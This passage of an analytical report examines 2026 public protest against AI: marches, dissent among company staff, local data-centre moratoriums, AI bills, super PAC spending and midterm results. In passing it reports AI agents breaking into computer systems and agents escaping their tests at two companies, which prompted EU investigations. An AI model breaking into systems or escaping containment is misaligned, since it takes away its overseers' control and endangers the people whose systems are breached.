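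Part of this gap comes from the poll, because someone who wants AI slowed down may have no sympathy for the people protesting about it. The 30% who wanted companies to stop, about 81 million people, are a fairer match for the Dutch sympathisers. On the generous estimate, one in 850 of them has protested, and the Dutch rate is still more than 40 times higher.

Circumstances also favoured the Dutch movement. It had spent years organising, often through churches, and it was opposing American missiles that NATO planned to station in the Netherlands. Almost anyone in the country could travel to The Hague and back in a day. Irreplaceable, by contrast, was about ten weeks old when it asked Americans to walk out on a Tuesday.

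Klandermans and Oegema found that movements lose people at four points. AI campaigns probably lose the most at the second, where supporters never receive an invitation to take part. This is easier for organisers to fix than indifference. National Nurses United, one of Irreplaceable's partners, has more than 200,000 members. If one in 20 of them had walked out on 20 October, about 10,000 nurses would have been on the streets, probably more than everyone who took part that day.

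### What "freeze" means to the people asking for it

The people who came out on 20 October gave very different reasons. Students at Florida A&M University were mainly worried about surveillance and about employers using AI to reject job applicants. People in Colorado talked to Denver7 about the climate, students who cheat with AI, and programmers graduating when employers no longer want them. Students at Purchase, in New York, talked about entry-level jobs and about people losing the ability to write. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union asked for "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). One sign in San Francisco was a call for water for people instead of data centres. Irreplaceable's web page leads with insiders' warnings of extinction, but none of the participants quoted in the reports from Florida, Colorado, New York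 and Boston mentioned extinction.

The two London marches in the following weeks showed the same division. On 21 November, all three PauseAI marchers quoted by Yeni Şafak talked about losing control of superintelligence or about human extinction. On 5 December, a bookkeeper on Pull the Plug's march complained about jobs, farmland, water and the wealth going to people at the top. Anews reported that campaigners against planned data centres had come from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff.

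Because of these differences, the groups would count different outcomes as success. PauseAI wants a halt to frontier AI research until developers know how to build powerful AI safely. Irreplaceable's organisers want a pause until the public has more say over AI, a share of the economic gains and stronger safety protections. The Denver organiser used the word "freeze" and then asked for a statewide moratorium on data centres. Humans First wants open decisions, protected water supplies and well-paid union jobs, and Kremer and some other organisers reject moratoriums altogether. A developer could meet all of Humans First's demands and then train a far more capable model in the new data centre.

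The demands do overlap in one way, because companies need data centres to train large models. A community that refuses a data centre makes the training PauseAI wants to stop slightly more expensive, whatever its residents think about superintelligence. The effect is small while developers can build somewhere else.

Most of the groups complain that nobody consulted them. Irreplaceable says that the people, not chief executives, should determine the future of AI. Pull the Plug wants to "Give ordinary people a real say", according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). Humans First's organisers say that communities deserve a voice before anyone approves a data centre. This is a grievance about unfair treatment, and it can anger people whether they fear higher water bills or human extinction. Research on protest suggests that such anger motivates people more than estimates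 of danger do. The grievance also connects groups from the MAGA right to the Sunrise Movement, which very few causes in American politics do.

PauseAI's leaders deliberately kept the group distinct when they joined this coalition. At the February march, Maxime Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about a great deal but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Lurken of Pull the Plug thought the two camps didn't have to compete, because people could discuss both the harms AI is already doing and unlikely but very serious future ones. Miller writes that worrying about job losses and autonomous weapons is a good step towards worrying about extinction. But he keeps PauseAI focused on future systems, and he is glad its name contains its demand, because that makes the demand harder to weaken.

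The groups also differ on tactics. PauseAI forbids civil disobedience, and one of its leaders said in 2024 that it should be the moderate base for other groups. UnHerd describes two American activists who met through PauseAI and bonded over the direct action it didn't allow. Pull the Plug has since taken up direct action openly in Britain. The experiments on radical flanks suggest this could help PauseAI by making it look reasonable, although interrupting a dinner is mild compared with the property damage in those experiments.

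### The staff who object

Dissent inside AI companies can put more pressure on them than marches do, because the companies need their staff. Irreplaceable called 20 October a walkout, a term from labour disputes, but local reports mostly describe students leaving class. That doesn't disrupt OpenAI's work, whereas a walkout by its researchers would disrupt it seriously.

Many people who work at AI companies share the marchers' view. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI for five years, wrote in September that he thinks AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". In July, 1,300 employees signed a letter asking for the means to slow down. That is about one in 15 if the parts of the leading companies that build advanced AI employ 20,000 people, which is only a guess. The rate is far higher than the public's, though signing a letter is easier than marching.

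Staff have forced companies to change course before. Google withdrew from Project Maven under pressure that came mainly from a petition with about 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations. Waging Nonviolence credits walkouts, but the big Google walkout of 2018 was about sexual harassment. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. The staff had about as much leverage as a workforce can have, and they used it to reinstate an executive whom the board had removed, which made it harder for the board to restrain him.

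The signatories of the July letter did not stop work, and a strike over safety would face obstacles that the 2023 revolt did not. A strike at one company helps its rivals, which is presumably why the signatories asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone. Many employees also own shares in the company that a strike would damage. Those most worried about the risk have reason to stay, because if they resign, less worried people will be left in charge of safety. Coxon decided that leaving and speaking out would do more good, while Hubinger has spoken out and stayed.

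Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023, partly to get safeguards against AI-written scripts and digital copies of performers. They had unions with strike funds, their contracts were expiring anyway, and AI directly threatened their livelihoods. Most AI researchers have no union, and their pay depends on AI development continuing.

Olson argued, however, that small groups organise more easily, and perhaps a few thousand researchers do the work that the leading companies could not quickly replace. Biologists achieved a complete halt in 1974 with a similar community, but AI researchers work for competing companies in competing countries.

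So far, dissenting staff have had more influence through what they know than through their ability to refuse work. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence carried such weight only because it came from an insider, and Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI hundreds of volunteers in a week. Staff may not keep their power to refuse, because companies will need their researchers' consent less as AI systems take over AI research, which was the subject of the July letter.

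## Has public concern changed AI policy or what AI companies do?

Since the start of 2026, American officials and voters have stopped many data centres. They have made few rules for the AI models that run in them, and most of these rules are voluntary. The table lists the main changes since late 2025, including some from abroad. A change counts as binding if somebody can enforce it. The last column is a judgement about whether worried citizens helped cause the change.

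| Date | Change | Binding? | Stated cause | Public pressure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers | Yes | Preventing mass casualties and very costly accidents | Little sign |
| All of 2026 | Local governments refuse or suspend data centres | Yes | Electricity, water, noise, land | Clearly |
| 14 July 2026 | New York State pauses permits for the largest data centres | Yes, for up to a year | Electricity bills, water, noise | Clearly |
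| 2 August 2026 | The EU can inspect AI models and fine their makers | Yes | A timetable set in 2024 | Little sign |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence | No, Congress has not passed it | The threat to humanity | Partly |
| Late September 2026 | The US and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | No | Handling incidents | Little sign |
| 29 September 2026 | AI companies sign a White House accord | No | Americans' fears about AI | Probably |
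| 3 November 2026 | Voters back 40 local limits on data centres | Yes, locally | Electricity, size, a say in decisions | Clearly |
| November 2026 | The US and China speak of human control of AI | No | Safety and military risk | Little sign |
| 30 November 2026 | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" | No | AI that improves itself without human direction | Possibly |

### How local opposition stopped data centres

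At least $260 billion of planned American data-centre investment had fallen through by early October after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Relae, a climate company with its own tracker, found much less for the same three months. It counted 16 stopped projects, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026), worth $64 billion (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Johnson also gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion.

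Data Center Watch, which also counts projects that opponents only delayed, found 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. It found 45 in the second quarter, worth $68 billion, Tom's Hardware reports. The trackers agree that 2026 has been much worse for developers than 2025, but disagree about whether the opposition has kept growing since the spring. The dollar figures are also uncertain. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. But developers may propose more sites than they mean to build on, which would make the losses look bigger than they are.

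Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally refused seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. A developer might withdraw because it ran short of power or money, but the 11 government decisions are hard to explain without residents' objections.

Some places adopted moratoriums before any developer had applied. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached its neighbours, and that Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one through 2031, citing its water supply.

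State governments have mostly been more reluctant. Legislators in 14 states proposed data center moratoriums early in the year. Maine came closest, but its Democratic governor vetoed the measure because it would have blocked a project in a town struggling after its mill closed. New York then became the first state to impose one, through an executive order by Governor Kathy Hochul. The state will issue no discretionary environmental permits for up to a year while it studies the effects and writes standards, except on applications it already considers complete (New York Governor's Office, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). The order covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, and Hochul has until the end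 of the year to decide on it.

Hochul was running for re-election, and voters were complaining about their electricity bills. Associated Press' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) also notes that the largest data centres had not been going to New York, so the state had less to lose from a pause than Texas did. But Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, also ordered a pause on connections to the grid that summer, along with an audit.

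On 3 November, voters in ten states backed new limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so residents had acted on their concern.

However, Capital B overstates the measures by describing them all as bans or halts. Many apply only to projects above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts, or for a limited period, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that voted for an outright ban on construction. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse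 it.

Public pressure is the only serious explanation for these decisions. Few insiders at AI companies were campaigning against data centers in Ohio, fear of China is a reason to build more of them, and the record first quarter came before AI agents broke into computer systems that summer. But the people applying the pressure were worried about bills, water and noise, problems they could recognize without technologists' warnings.

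### Do the local wins slow AI or only move it?

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that New York's pause would push companies to invest elsewhere. A local pause can leave companies free to build nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, stopped new data centres for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion one in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, which is outside Superior's control.

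The largest American technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Heatmap counts $260 billion in cancelled projects, but that money would have been spent over several years. If the projects would have taken four years to build, they amount to $65 billion a year, or about 8% of the companies' expected 2026 spending. The real loss is smaller because some of that money will go to other sites. Four years is a guess, but any plausible figure leaves most of the planned spending intact.

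It is also too early to see the effect on AI. A building refused at the planning stage would not have opened for some years, so these decisions did not affect the models that companies released in the autumn of 2026. If refusals kept spreading, developers could eventually run out of places with enough power and willing neighbours.

The limits may help some of the companies that residents are angry with. Most apply to new projects, and state law often protects developers' existing approvals. The National Law Review article, which advises developers, says approved and working data centres seem to be gaining value because they face less new competition. It also suggests projects with their own power supply may do well under caps on electricity demand. Tom's Hardware reports that many companies are already building gas plants on site, so a cap meant to protect the grid could lead to more local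 pollution.

So far the local campaigns have probably delayed and moved data centres, and made them more expensive, without noticeably slowing AI development. Statewide action comes closer to slowing it, but New York's pause lasts a year at most.

### Rules for the models themselves

The RAISE Act is the only American change in the table that is a law about how companies develop AI. The version the legislature passed required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents and avoid unreasonable risks of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Hochul signed a revised version in December 2025. Few voters were probably following the bill. In Culpepper's account of quiet politics, business usually wins when the public isn't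 paying attention, but Alex Bores, a legislator with a technical background, got a bill through anyway.

Members of Congress introduced more AI bills after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Days after the disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The timing suggests that the break-in prompted the Kill Switch Act, although its sponsors may already have had a draft.

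Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter. Companies that broke the ban could lose their charter and have to hand over their technology for destruction, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Casar said the bill would also stop AI from building AI.

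The Sanders-Casar bill to ban AI superintelligence had several causes. In their press release, printed in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors said that recent months had shown that AI can hack computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* connects the bill to Jacob Coxon and other insiders. Current staff at AI companies also endorsed it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe. The insiders supplied much of the argument, and public worry made the bill more attractive for Sanders and Casar to sponsor six weeks before an election.

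The bill had very little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors had asked Democrats to make it a priority if they won both chambers. Democrats won both, but President Trump can veto whatever they pass.

Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and on 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He apparently thought "superintelligence" was just a better name for AI. A week later he signed an accord with Elon Musk, OpenAI's president, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. He called it "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

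The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the results. Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* points out that companies choose their own auditors, need not publish the findings and face no penalty for breaking these promises. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* adds that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of these measures.

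The AP article describes the meeting, held five weeks before the midterm elections, as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. The executives also agreed to help communities near data centres by supporting schools or cutting energy costs. Voters' worries are therefore a likely reason that the president held a ceremony about AI safety after calling the warnings a hoax. The summer's hacks and Amodei's calls for regulation may also have contributed. The accord is not binding.

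### What governments did abroad

Public pressure is harder to identify as a cause of the changes outside the United States. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but European lawmakers had set that date two years earlier. On 4 December Reuters carried a report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over the agents that had escaped from their tests. Those incidents are enough to explain the planned investigations without public pressure.

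Security fears are the main reason for the AI talks between the United States and China. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump said soon afterwards that he hadn't wanted to do anything "because we're leading". After Trump met Xi Jinping in November, China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

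The British government has come closest to repeating the technologists' warnings. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain will promote the compact while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027. ControlAI had spent much of the previous two years giving British lawmakers similar warnings, so its lobbying may have helped, but no published evidence shows that it did. In September a parliamentary committee asked for a British AI law, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

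### How voters ranked AI

All 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of Senate seats were up for election on 3 November. AI ranked well behind living costs both before and after the vote.

| When | What people said about the issue | Living costs or the economy | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published 8 October | Very important to their vote | 84% | 44% |
| 8–12 October | Among the most important issues in their vote | 84% | 35% |
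| Election day | A crucial or major factor in their vote | About 90% | 56%, for AI and data centres |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), where AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. The second comes from an AP-NORC poll reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). EconoTimes also cites a Gallup poll in which 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

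The 56% figure, from exit polling reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, probably makes AI sound like a bigger election issue than it was. Only about a quarter of voters called AI crucial in a survey of roughly 100,000, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). Respondents in polls like these can also call every issue important, and when voters had to pick their top two issues in a summer poll, few chose AI.

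The two columns of the table partly overlap, though, because many Americans blame data centres for their electricity bills. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said residents brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Some voters who told pollsters they cared most about living costs were probably thinking partly of data centres.

### The money on both sides

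A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy, and both got most of their money from the technology industry. Leading the Future wants one national AI framework to replace state laws. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First wants stricter rules, and about half of the $80 million it had raised came from Anthropic.

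By the end of the midterm campaign, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. One part of the industry outspent another in favour of regulation, so it would be misleading to call this a fight between the industry and the public. Musk spent more than $445 million, mostly for Republicans, which was several times the two networks' combined spending.

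Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June. With 85% of votes counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%, according to HR NEWS (2026).

Bores blamed his loss on the AI industry's "oligarchs", and the margin of about four points was small enough for Leading the Future's spending to have made the difference. But that group spent roughly $8 million against him, while Public First spent about $13 million for him. A committee backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on Lasher, who also had the support of Hochul and the retiring congressman, so Lasher might well have won anyway. Some observers even thought the attacks helped Bores by letting him run as the AI industry's enemy.

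The primary may have made the networks more cautious. The Intercept, an American news site, analysed election filings and found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. It attributes their retreat from those races to the public's dislike of AI and data centres. Brockman also backed out of a further $25 million donation in September.

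Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 of them won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway.

### Did AI decide any races in November?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and many of them had run against data centres or the technology industry. Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent in Ohio "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for an immediate moratorium and defeated Governor Abbott, who had introduced his own pause. Two new members of the House, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, had written AI laws in Colorado and California.

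Democrats were winning almost everywhere that was competitive in the midterms, so a victory by a Democrat who opposed data centres is weak evidence that opposing them helped. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, present the results as a repudiation of Silicon Valley, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about prices and the Iran war, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Before the election, Data Center Watch had seen little evidence that data centres consistently decided who won.

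Voters in Texas had reasons to dislike data centres, but inflation may also have influenced their votes. About two in ten told pollsters that inflation had caused them severe hardship, and three quarters of that group voted for the Democratic Senate candidate. Comparing Republicans who opposed data centres with Republicans who supported them in similar districts would be a better test of whether the issue affected votes.

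The local ballot measures are clearer evidence because people were voting only on data centres. In Ohio, which Trump had won three times, voters approved 21 restrictions. But residents who vote to keep a data centre out of their town may not choose a senator on the same grounds.

### What AI companies did after the warnings

The heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council on 23 September that they were willing to slow down, and urged governments to agree on global safety rules. A few days later Sam Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model.

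Some of OpenAI's actions supported this. It reportedly halted training for two weeks in August, and the day before the interview it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Public alarm in September can't have caused the August halt, which ended before Coxon resigned. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened shortly before that halt, is a much more likely cause. The cause of the September halt is harder to identify, because by then the company was under pressure from its own staff, the White House and the public.

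Other conduct points the opposite way. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November criticised it for this and called it "not a safe AI company". There is no sign that the September warnings slowed the release of new models either:

- Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently.
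- Meta introduced its most capable models, the Muse Wonder series, on 12 October and a cheaper one within four weeks.
- By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI held the top two places in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

The companies were already training many of these models before September, so the releases don't show that they refused to slow down afterwards. A company that heeded the warnings that month might not have visibly slowed down until 2027. Companies could still have held back finished models, as OpenAI briefly did, but most kept releasing theirs.

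A company can call for a joint slowdown while racing ahead without being hypocritical, because stopping alone may only let a rival take the lead. How companies respond to rules that would bind all of them is therefore a better test of their promises. Anthropic paid millions to a group that supports regulation, while OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against the lawmaker who wrote New York's law.

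Neither choice proves much about motives. Anthropic could gain from rules that were harder on its competitors than on itself, and according to the Intercept it gave the money on condition that nobody spent it on elections. Brockman decided to withhold the second $25 million in the same month as the warnings, so he may have been responding to public concern, or he may have decided that the first donation was a poor investment.

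### Is AI becoming a party issue?

*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that in late 2025, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By October 2026, the parties' supporters differed clearly on other questions. Pew found that 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans. Among Democratic supporters, 75% disliked politicians who backed building data centres nearby, compared with 44% of Republican supporters.

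These are different questions, so comparing them can't show that the gap grew. YouGov's repeated question about AI ending humanity is better evidence, and liberals and conservatives have moved apart on it. On data centres, both sides still lean the same way. Only 14% of Republican supporters said they liked politicians who wanted to build them nearby, and most of the rest were indifferent or opposed.

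The parties' leaders and donors are probably further apart than their voters. Trump says communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor", and Musk, Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman gave mainly to Republicans. Casar wants the new Democratic majority in the House to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. The Alabama Reflector reported in late November that some leading House Democrats were calling for a national moratorium on new data centres.

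Republican voters could turn against the campaigns if they came to see them as a Democratic cause, much as party competition weakened French opposition to nuclear power after Fukushima. Republicans who now dislike a nearby data centre might come to defend it.

A party can also help a campaign in ways that scattered sympathisers can't, such as holding hearings and issuing subpoenas, and Democrats will be able to do both from January. Passing a law is harder because they would need two thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans, to override Trump's veto. The Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills already have Republican sponsors, which gives them a better chance than the ban on superintelligence.
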